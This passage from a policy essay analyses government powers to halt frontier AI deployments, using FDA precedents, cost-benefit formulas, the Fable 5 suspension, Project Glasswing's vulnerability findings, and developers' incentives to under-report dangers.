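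The case is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia captured BIS. It is better evidence of how much access a large company can have, if Teter was right that the head of BIS had let him approach the people working on the case. Developers facing a halt would seek similar access, and BIS has no published rules on who may contact whom during a halt.

### Does halt authority protect incumbents?

Most proposals exempt small firms. Anthropic's framework, for instance, would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only their models above a compute threshold. Such exemptions address much of the worry about start-ups, but not about firms that are about to exceed the revenue or spending limits.

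Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, the rule begins at $500 million in revenue, and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. Just below the threshold, it earns $100 million. If it grows to $550 million, it earns $110 million but pays $20 million to comply, which leaves $90 million. Its revenue has to pass $600 million before it earns more than it did below the threshold. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would get through that range in about three months, so the threshold would hardly slow it down. A company that grows slowly might stay small or sell itself to a larger rival.

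For a firm trying to compete at the frontier, the cost of training is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance. If one training run costs $1 billion, $20 million for compliance adds 2%.

Even a fair rule for halting deployments could hurt small developers more than large ones. A company with many products can survive a three-month halt on one of them, but a company with a single model and two months of cash would fail, even if officials later admitted the halt was a mistake. Regulators may also be more reluctant to halt a model that hospitals and banks rely on than a small company's model that few people depend on.

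Competitors might exploit the power too. A company could report a rival's jailbreak in the hope of gaining its customers. Amazon's warning preceded the June order, but Amazon had invested in Anthropic and so had reason not to want Fable taken offline. Stigler gave the example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. Companies that sell access to hosted models may have a similar reason to want open-weight models suppressed, since customers can run those models themselves.

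So far, the American record does not fit this theory well. The government's interventions in the summer of 2026 fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, while open-weight models were exempt from its testing framework. If halt authority reliably protected large developers, OpenAI should want it as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic could still gain if the law required safety work that it already does but its rivals would have to start paying for. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this motive for a company to support turning its own practices into law, so that competitors have to match them.

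*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though large firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage. It suggests that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from industries whose work AI threatens, including law, media and healthcare. A medical association might, for example, call a model unsafe because it gives good medical advice cheaply. If the regulator could halt deployments only over catastrophic risks, it could more easily reject such a complaint.

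### Weak oversight also suits large developers

Large developers can benefit from having no effective regulator. They already have the computing power, customers and money for the next training run. Without a halt power, they can release a dangerous model before a more careful competitor finishes testing. Birhane and colleagues point to a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

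Large developers could still get the policy they want if governments had no power to halt deployments. If an agency had that power but was too close to the industry to use it, dangerous models would reach the public much as they would without it. The law could still make matters worse if it treated the agency's approval as a defence in court or overrode stricter state rules, because a captured regulator would then shield developers from lawsuits and state regulators that might otherwise hold them to account.

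## What do slow or mistaken halts cost?

Even independent officials with good motives will sometimes halt a model that was safe enough or allow one that was not. They can't eliminate both kinds of error, because they never have complete evidence about a new model. If they halt on weaker evidence, they will stop more dangerous models but also more safe ones. Better tests reduce both kinds of error but take time, and even a justified halt does unnecessary harm if it continues after the danger has passed.

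### Which mistakes do officials get blamed for?

The economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed in *Is the FDA too cautious?* (2022), thinks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too cautious because only one of its two kinds of error is visible. If it approves a bad drug, the victims can be identified and their families can complain, but the patients who die because it held back a good drug are "buried in an invisible graveyard". Officials who want to keep their jobs therefore have good reason to ask for another study before approving a drug.

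The thalidomide scandal shows how much a visible disaster can influence legislation. The drug caused birth defects in Europe, but the FDA had used its existing powers to keep it off the American market, apart from supplies some doctors received for experimental use. Congress still passed a much stricter drug law in 1962. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that it would have done so without the scandal.

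Tabarrok's argument applies best when officials block an AI model before release, since nobody has used it and few people will miss it. It applies less well when they suspend a popular model. Fable 5's users noticed its suspension within hours, and security experts soon objected in public, while nobody could point to an attack that the order had prevented. Officials may therefore be too cautious before a release and too reluctant to act after one. The FAA's failure to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash is consistent with such reluctance.

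Industry, patients and politicians also push regulators to approve. In 2016 the FDA approved the first drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy over its advisory committee's objections, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But the study of such disagreements that RAPS was covering found that the FDA was more conservative overall than its expert committees. Critics have accused the agency both of approving and of rejecting drugs too readily, and according to an essay in the Cato Institute's archive, there is "no obvious way to decide who is right".

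Industry funding can add to the pressure on a regulator to meet deadlines. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported in 2008 that drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA would spend on reviewing new drugs that year. In return, the agency promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months. An AI agency funded on similar terms would have a strong reason to keep to its schedule.

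Before the June executive order, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug approval. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then stressed that the goal was to support innovation and avoid bureaucracy. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro takes the exchange as a sign that technical decisions become political once a release needs permission.

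### A simple rule for weighing a halt

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm the halt would avoid if it is, *c* the cost of each day without the model, and *T* the number of days. A halt is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *c* × *T*

Suppose, using invented values, that each day of a halt costs $20 million and the possible harm is $10 billion. A 19-day halt, the length of time Fable 5 was offline, costs $380 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is above 3.8%. A 180-day halt costs $3.6 billion, so it is worthwhile only if that probability is above 36%. The table, whose values are also invented, adds two other halt lengths and two other sizes of harm.

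| Length of halt | Total cost | Required probability if the harm is $1 billion | If it is $10 billion | If it is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $140 million | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 19 days | $380 million | 38% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| 30 days | $600 million | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 180 days | $3.6 billion | Never worthwhile | 36% | 3.6% |

The daily cost, *c*, is the loss to everyone, which can differ a lot from the developer's lost revenue. If customers switch to a rival's model nearly as good, they lose little, and the rival gains much of what the developer loses. A business with software built around the halted model may lose far more than it was paying for it. *c* also includes any security benefits people lose during the halt.

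*H* includes only the harm that the halt would prevent, which is why Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models matters so much. If attackers could get most of the same help elsewhere, and $9 billion of a $10 billion harm would happen anyway, the halt would prevent only $1 billion. The required probability for a 19-day halt would then rise from 3.8% to 38%.

Under this rule, a short halt for testing is also much easier to justify than a long one. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Releasing the model has an expected harm of $500 million, far less than the $3.6 billion cost of a 180-day halt. But suppose seven days of testing would show whether the danger is real, and fixing a dangerous model would take the remaining 173 days. The first week costs $140 million. The other 173 days would cost $3.46 billion, but there is only a 5% chance of needing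 them, so they add $173 million on average. The expected total is $313 million, less than the $500 million from releasing at once. So officials can be right to halt a model that is probably safe, provided they test it during the halt and release it promptly if it turns out to be safe.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule treats irreversible harms like any other loss of the same size. Officials can lift a halt next month, but they can't undo a pandemic. This is a good reason to halt at a lower probability than the rule requires when the possible harm is catastrophic. But delay can also do irreversible harm, so not every doubt should lead to a halt. If a model would have helped doctors diagnose a fatal illness sooner, some patients may die before the halt ends.

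Officials also have to guess *p* and *H*, and multiplying the average of each can badly misstate the expected harm. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to be a minor risk, with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, or a serious one, with a 9% chance of causing $19 billion. The expected harm is $10 million in the first case and $1.71 billion in the second, for an average of $860 million, which would justify a halt of up to 43 days. Multiplying the average probability (5%) by the average harm ($10 billion) gives only $500 million, or 25 days. This estimate is too low because harm is both more likely and larger in the second case, a pattern that seems reasonable to expect of frontier models.

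A halt also harms the developer and its customers, while the people it protects may never have used the model. It could pass the test and still bankrupt a small company that did nothing wrong. In principle the government could compensate the company for a false alarm. That would be fairer and might make officials more careful about ordering a halt, but it could also make them reluctant to act on a real danger.

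### What the 1962 drug law cost

Economists have studied these trade-offs most closely in medicine, where regulators have made thousands of decisions. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a new drug on safety grounds. A 1962 law removed the time limit and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA found it safe and effective. The law also gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

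American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. These are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before, and they include almost all the important breakthroughs. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a statistical model from 1948–62 data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted that companies would otherwise have introduced about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. A comparison with Britain gave his conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

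Peltzman then compared the value patients lost with the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs. He estimated the lost value at $300–400 million a year. The savings were much smaller, even on pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs. He concluded that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all American spending on prescription drugs.

The main weakness is the estimate of what would have happened without the law, which rests on 15 annual observations. If promising discoveries were becoming harder to find, or companies had grown more cautious after thalidomide, the law's estimated effect would include declines it didn't cause. Peltzman also left drug safety out of this calculation, but he reported in a separate study that including unusually harmful and beneficial drugs made the law look worse.

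Peltzman's claim that the law did little to screen out bad drugs specifically is also open to doubt. In the American Medical Association ratings he used to check it, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) were possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (just under 10%) from 1964–70. He considered the difference suggestive but statistically uncertain, and calculated that waste took up about the same fraction of new drugs' value in both periods.

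One part of Peltzman's argument transfers poorly to AI. He found that the 16 doubtful drugs from 1960–62 lost an average of about 13% of their market share a year between their first and fourth years on sale, although four of them gained share. Buyers were therefore already doing some of the regulator's work. A company can similarly find out whether a model writes good software, but it has no reason to stop paying for that model because a stranger is using it to plan an attack.

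His results do suggest a kind of loss that the rule for a single halt leaves out. Much of the loss he found came from drugs that companies never developed because the new requirements made development too expensive. A developer that expects long or unpredictable reviews might likewise build fewer models, and officials would not see the models it gave up.

### Should the standard of proof vary?

The FDA's usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that doesn't work. Statisticians call this mistake a false positive, but for AI halts it corresponds to a missed danger, because the regulator allows something it should have stopped. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the standard that would do the least harm overall. They used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless treatment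 against that of rejecting a useful one.

For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the study found that the FDA should accept a much higher chance of approving a useless drug, up to 27.9%, because patients have so little to lose by trying it. A later version gave a range of 23.9% to 27.8%. For less serious cancers that patients survive for many years, and that already have several effective treatments, the same method can give a threshold below 2.5%. The FDA could therefore be too strict about some diseases and too lenient about others.

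These thresholds depend on how the researchers value each kind of harm and how likely they think a new treatment is to work. The method also treats the quality of the evidence as fixed, but a looser standard might encourage companies to run weaker trials.

The general point holds despite those doubts, and it applies to AI. Officials should need less evidence to suspend a model for a week when its users have good alternatives than to withdraw one that hospitals depend on. They should also accept more false alarms about pathogens than about minor software flaws. But nobody can yet calculate a threshold for AI as precise as 27.9%, because tests for loss of control, unlike clinical trials, have no known error rates.

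### Do deadlines cause bad decisions?

In 1992, after years of complaints that the FDA was too slow, Congress let it charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the effect using 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, approvals clustered just before the deadline. For priority drugs, which had a six-month limit, a pending application was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

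Deadlines made it obvious to everyone when the FDA was late, and being late put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. The damage from approving a drug too hastily, however, might take years to appear. Once the FDA had missed a deadline, it had much less reason to hurry, because the drug no longer counted towards its target.

Carpenter had already reported a link between deadlines and safety problems in a 2008 study with Zucker and Avorn, then corrected errors in the data. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). The 2012 study looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92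 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review and would end up close to the deadline anyway. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by also comparing the drugs with others approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and report that the results held. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had also disputed the earlier study as an FDA economist, so the agency's side had an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the correction wrong.

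There is therefore much stronger evidence that deadlines affect when officials decide than that they make drugs less safe. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if deadlines cause some bad approvals, quicker access to good drugs could outweigh the harm.

### Seven weeks at the top

A few months' delay matters more to an AI developer than to a drug company, which can sell a successful drug for years. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of that time.

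A 30-day review shortens a developer's lead only if its competitors don't have to wait too. Suppose developer A finishes a leading model today and developer B will finish a better one in 49 days. If only A's model needs a review, A leads for 19 days instead of 49. If both models need one, A leads from day 30 to day 79, which is still 49 days. Users get each model a month later, but the delays don't add up across generations as long as developers can work on the next model during the review. A review that applies to every developer therefore harms competition much less than a halt aimed at one company.

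How long a model stays at the top is also only a rough measure of its commercial life, because customers don't all leave when a slightly better model appears. The differences can be tiny. In Epoch AI's table, Fable 5 scores 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scores 161.3, each with a margin of uncertainty several points wide. Fable 5 did not lead this index when the government took it offline, but Anthropic still had a great deal to lose.

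The known delays to American models in the summer of 2026 lasted 12 and 19 days, and the executive order allows up to 30 days of early access. Some of that time could overlap with the developer's own testing, which would shorten the delay. Castro argues that federal reviews are too slow for products that companies replace within months, and points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that long would make an AI model worthless, but the comparison is more useful as a warning about how long reviews might become than as an estimate of how long they take now.

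Unpredictability, which the June halt made plain, may be the more immediate problem. The Cato Institute considers FDA approval deeply flawed, but concedes that the agency has to decide on technical grounds, which gives companies some idea of what to expect. If one agency always takes 30 days, and another takes 10 days nine times out of ten and 210 days the other time, both average 30 days. A developer can plan a launch around the first, but with the second it faces a one-in-ten chance that its model will be out of date before anyone can buy it.

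### What happens when the deadline passes?

A review deadline has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. One option is to let the developer release the model. American drug law worked this way before 1962, and OpenAI has proposed it for reviews by CAISI. This stops officials from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But a dangerous model could reach the public because an agency was short of staff, and officials running out of time might refuse a safe model to avoid missing the deadline.

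The alternative is to keep the model off the market until officials approve it, as drug law has done since 1962. This protects the public when an agency is too overworked to finish its review, but it also lets an agency avoid blame by waiting, which may leave the developer with no decision to appeal. Fees like the FDA's can encourage officials to finish on time without releasing the product automatically, but approvals drop after a missed deadline, which suggests that late cases may then wait even longer.

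The cost rule can help choose between them. Suppose a review needs another 30 days at $20 million a day, or $600 million in total, and the possible harm is again $10 billion. If the tests so far suggest a 1% chance of danger, the expected harm is $100 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so the developer should be free to release. If they suggest 20%, the expected harm is $2 billion and the model should stay barred. A law could apply this rule by allowing release after the deadline unless officials had already put specific evidence of danger in writing, in which case they would get a short, fixed extension.

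For a hosted model, the $10 billion probably overstates what the extra 30 days would prevent, because officials could still suspend the model if the remaining tests went badly. They could not do that with an open-weight model once it was released, so the law should require less evidence to keep blocking its release.

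## Could a halt block releases that make people safer?

A halt can make people less safe if the model it stops was helping to protect them. Often the danger and the protection come from the same ability. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief get in, or help the bank fix the flaw first. Officials therefore have to compare what attackers and defenders would each do without the model.

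### How a halt can reduce safety

A halt may deprive defenders of a tool for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly their first month with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

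These figures may exaggerate the benefit. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among open-source flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, losing access to it harms defenders less.

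If a government halts a model, its users may switch to an older model or one with weaker safeguards. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the research group FAR.AI found three jailbreaks that made V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comply with nearly all harmful requests. A halt that sent Fable 5's users to V4-Pro would make misuse easier.

A safety update may have to wait for approval. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak on Monday and has a better filter ready on Wednesday. If the law treats the updated model as a new release and officials take 30 days to review it, the public uses the vulnerable version for another month. The law could let developers install safety updates immediately and have officials check them afterwards, but hurried fixes can cause damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes a week in November when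 Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others had outages, possibly because they had rushed to patch their software.

A halt may also keep outside researchers from studying the model. While Fable 5 was offline, an independent tester could try Amazon's jailbreak on rival models but not on Fable. Even if Anthropic had kept the service open to Americans, the order would have excluded foreign evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview. An order could exempt approved evaluators, but officials would then decide who can check their reasons for the halt.

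### The refused expansion of Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose on its own not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave the model to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, and in April 2026 it wanted to add roughly 70 more. An administration official told Bloomberg on 29 April that the White House objected to the expansion (Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

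The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons for the opposition. Officials feared misuse, with some grounds, since a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. David Sacks was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

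The fear of misuse is the better reason. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking access each month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that month is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 45% with 120. Officials could reduce this risk by demanding better security from new partners instead of refusing them all.

The computing argument has less to do with public safety. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the agency with operations against foreign adversaries. If computing capacity really was short, officials may have put some of those operations ahead of civilian defence.

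No law appears to have required Anthropic to obey. Transformer says the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and its leverage was the threat of a worse relationship with the company. It still argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities like these, and blames legislators for leaving officials to improvise.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. He thinks defenders badly need a head start and that government review of the most capable models could be right if done well, but he expects officials to do it poorly. He reports that the policy analyst Neil Chilson saw little harm in the refusal to allow this expansion and worried more about the precedent. Chilson thinks arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies. Mowshowitz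 adds that the harm is small only if the refusal was wise.

The delay was short. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

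The refusal therefore delayed the original 70 organisations by about five weeks. If they had matched the first 50, which each found around 200 serious flaws in a month, they could have found some 14,000 in that time. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic had started with companies whose software is especially important. The organisations would also still have had to fix the flaws they found.

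### Europe's wait for access

European officials were also waiting for access to Mythos. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that by mid-May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI was sharing its cybersecurity model with the EU. Large American banks already had Mythos. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not rely on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses.

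Accounts differ on who was keeping Europe out. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic wanted to give important European companies access and that the White House was refusing. He asks whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans or even hack them, but he offers no evidence for the last two motives. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, suggests that Anthropic itself may have preferred a few proven testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Unlike the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of such testing.

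On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department's order cut Europe off again. ENISA may never have used Mythos. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* says Anthropic gave ENISA access at the start of June, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes an offer whose security terms the two sides were still negotiating.

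Excluding European defenders can also hurt Americans, because Europeans and Americans use much of the same software. If a German company fixes a flaw in a program that American hospitals run, those hospitals are safer too.

### The security specialists' letter

Two days after the Fable 5 order, security specialists published *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it. Signatories included the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The letter had more than 40 signatures on the first evening and nearly 150 two days later.

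The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without "any real risk to justify it", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 also offered the ability that had alarmed officials.

Stamos told Axios that this ability was writing a "proof of concept", code that shows how someone could exploit a flaw. Attackers can build on such code, but security teams use it to confirm flaws and test fixes. He said Fable could not search all of Linux, a widely used operating system, for security flaws. Only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

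The letter's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi can do what Fable did, neither attackers nor defenders lose much when Fable goes offline. The complaint about defenders is stronger for Mythos 5, which the same order took away from vetted partners. According to Stamos, it could do things the public models could not. Those partners had only had Mythos 5 for three days, but the security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster said the halt would cut short work that many companies were doing with Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

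Some of the damage could outlast the halt. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports fears that developers will remove abilities defenders rely on to avoid a similar order. Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, said no fix for the jailbreak would leave the model equally useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because the filter Anthropic added before Fable's return also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Stamos went further, saying the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". That looks too strong, since Fable was back within three weeks and approved organisations could use Mythos 5 even sooner.

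### What do people use instead?

A halted model should be compared with whatever people would use in its place. In a hypothetical example, attackers would misuse a model 100 times in a month, and defenders would use it to fix 100 flaws. If officials halt it, both groups turn to substitutes.

| | Model available | Model halted | Effect of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of misuse | 100 | 90 | 10 fewer |
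| Defensive fixes | 100 | 70 | 30 fewer |

Suppose a halt prevents 10 cases of misuse but also blocks 30 fixes. It makes people safer only if an average case of misuse does more than three times as much harm as an average fix prevents. If each fix would prevent $1 million of harm, the halt gives up $30 million of protection. It is worthwhile if each case of misuse would do $5 million of harm, because it then prevents $50 million of harm in total. At $2 million per case, it prevents only $20 million and leaves people worse off.

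If the substitutes have weaker safeguards, misuse could even rise above 100 cases, and the halt would then do harm on both counts.

Most flaws never lead to an attack, so an average fix may prevent much less than $1 million of harm. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a Times Leader editorial, cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws that became public in the first half of 2026. If an exploited flaw causes $100 million of harm, an average fix prevents $200,000 of harm. Losing 30 fixes then costs $6 million, and the halt is worthwhile if each case of misuse costs more than $600,000.

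That calculation probably undervalues the fixes. Hackers may have left many of those flaws alone because defenders had already repaired them, and few attackers had a model like Mythos at the time. As such models spread, the 0.2% could rise.

### The case for letting defenders go first

Supporters of a halt can reply that attackers may benefit from a new model much sooner than defenders do. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. A delay, or a release limited to defenders, gives them time to do this before attackers have the same tool.

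Evidence from 2026 supports much of this reply. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. Volunteers run many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A copy of Anthropic's figures at Openwall (2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities disclosed by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled to about 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

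The number of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. VulnCheck sells security data, but most of the flaws remain unfixed by either count. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, because otherwise the backlog would be much smaller.

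Sorting real flaws from false alarms takes much of the time. OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, now receives as many as 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one in ten of its vulnerability reports over the past year led to a published security flaw.

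Companies that control their own code can move faster. Anthropic says its customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But even a rich company may need a lot of help. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

Attackers can exploit a flaw in as little as 29 minutes, down from days, according to an IBM executive quoted in TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready has also become less effective, because AI agents can turn public clues into a working attack.

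### How long a head start do defenders need?

Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a study in which companies needed about 55 days on average to fix serious flaws in their applications. If defenders and attackers get a model on the same day, attackers could have most of those 55 days to exploit the flaws it finds. A two-month head start would let defenders fix many of them first.

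The other study covered flaws in components that companies had taken from outside suppliers, and found that half were still unfixed after 358 days. If companies fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, a two-month head start is enough to fix only 11% of the flaws, and a six-month head start 29%. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, so a head start is likely to end with much of this software still exposed.

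A limited release is therefore most useful if it gives access to the people who can repair widely used software, and if they get help with the repairs. The White House's refusal denied such people access for five weeks, a tenth to a fifth of the time Anthropic thought was left. The June order's criteria for access were also poor. IAPP points out that it sorted people by nationality instead of by threat, so its terms excluded a French specialist protecting a power grid but not an American criminal.

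### When each side has the better case

A halt is more likely to make people safer when attackers have no good substitute for the model and a single attack could do enormous harm. The case for a halt is stronger if defenders need a long time to fix weaknesses and can use the delay to do so. A model that helps people make pathogens could meet these conditions, though officials could still let vetted vaccine researchers use it.

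Keeping a model available is better when attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, when the substitutes have weaker safeguards, or when defenders control the software and can fix it within days. Fable 5 seems closer to this case if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was accurate.

Releasing a model like Mythos Preview only to defenders is usually better than halting it fully or launching it publicly, but this is possible only while the developer controls the weights. The evidence on slow patching supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, but it gives little support to the White House's decision to keep it from 70 more organisations, unless officials had good reason to think those organisations would leak it.

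## Would developers report less and keep more secret?

A developer that tests its model thoroughly is more likely to find something alarming, and if it tells the government, officials may stop the model. A rival that runs fewer tests and finds nothing can keep selling. The power to stop deployments could therefore lead developers to report fewer dangers, although officials need those reports to use the power well. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI, which tests models only when developers agree, if that information could lead to enforcement.

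### How to avoid a damaging notice

A developer could tell officials much less without lying to them. It might:

- run fewer tests, since a company that never measures whether its model helps people make pathogens has no result to report;
- define its danger thresholds narrowly, for example by counting only help that would let a complete beginner build a weapon, which would leave out a model that saves a trained biologist six months;
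- report late, on the grounds that it is still confirming the result;
- leave voluntary testing, or give outside testers less access;
- keep the model for internal use, where a ban on release doesn't apply.

Most of these choices can also be innocent. Further checks prevent false alarms, and thorough tests are expensive. OpenAI, for example, said it had delayed its Medicare warning because it wanted to understand the facts first. An outsider would struggle to tell a careful company from one that was stalling.

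The warning that led to the Fable 5 order came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have prevented the order by keeping quiet. Another developer might decide to give outsiders fewer chances to find a jailbreak.

### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a developer has found a danger and is deciding whether to report it. Let *q* be the chance that officials discover its silence, *S* the penalty for silence, *h* the chance that a report leads to a halt, and *D* the cost of the halt to the developer. Reporting pays when

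*q* × *S* > *h* × *D*

If, for illustration, *q* is 0.1, *h* is 0.3 and *D* is $1 billion, a report has an expected cost of $300 million, so the penalty for silence must exceed $3 billion. A fine of $2 million a day would take 1,500 days, or just over four years, to reach that amount, and the model would be long out of date by then.

Larger fines are only one way to change the result. The table shows how the required penalty falls if officials detect failures to report more often, order fewer halts after reports, or make halts cheaper.

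| Change to the example | Penalty must exceed | Days at $2 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 1,500 |
| Officials discover half of all silences | $600 million | 300 |
| One report in ten leads to a halt | $1 billion | 500 |
| A shorter halt costs $200 million | $600 million | 300 |
| All three changes | $40 million | 20 |

A fine, like a damages award, can't cost a developer more than it has. If a developer has $500 million in assets and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss from not reporting is at most $50 million, however large the fine.

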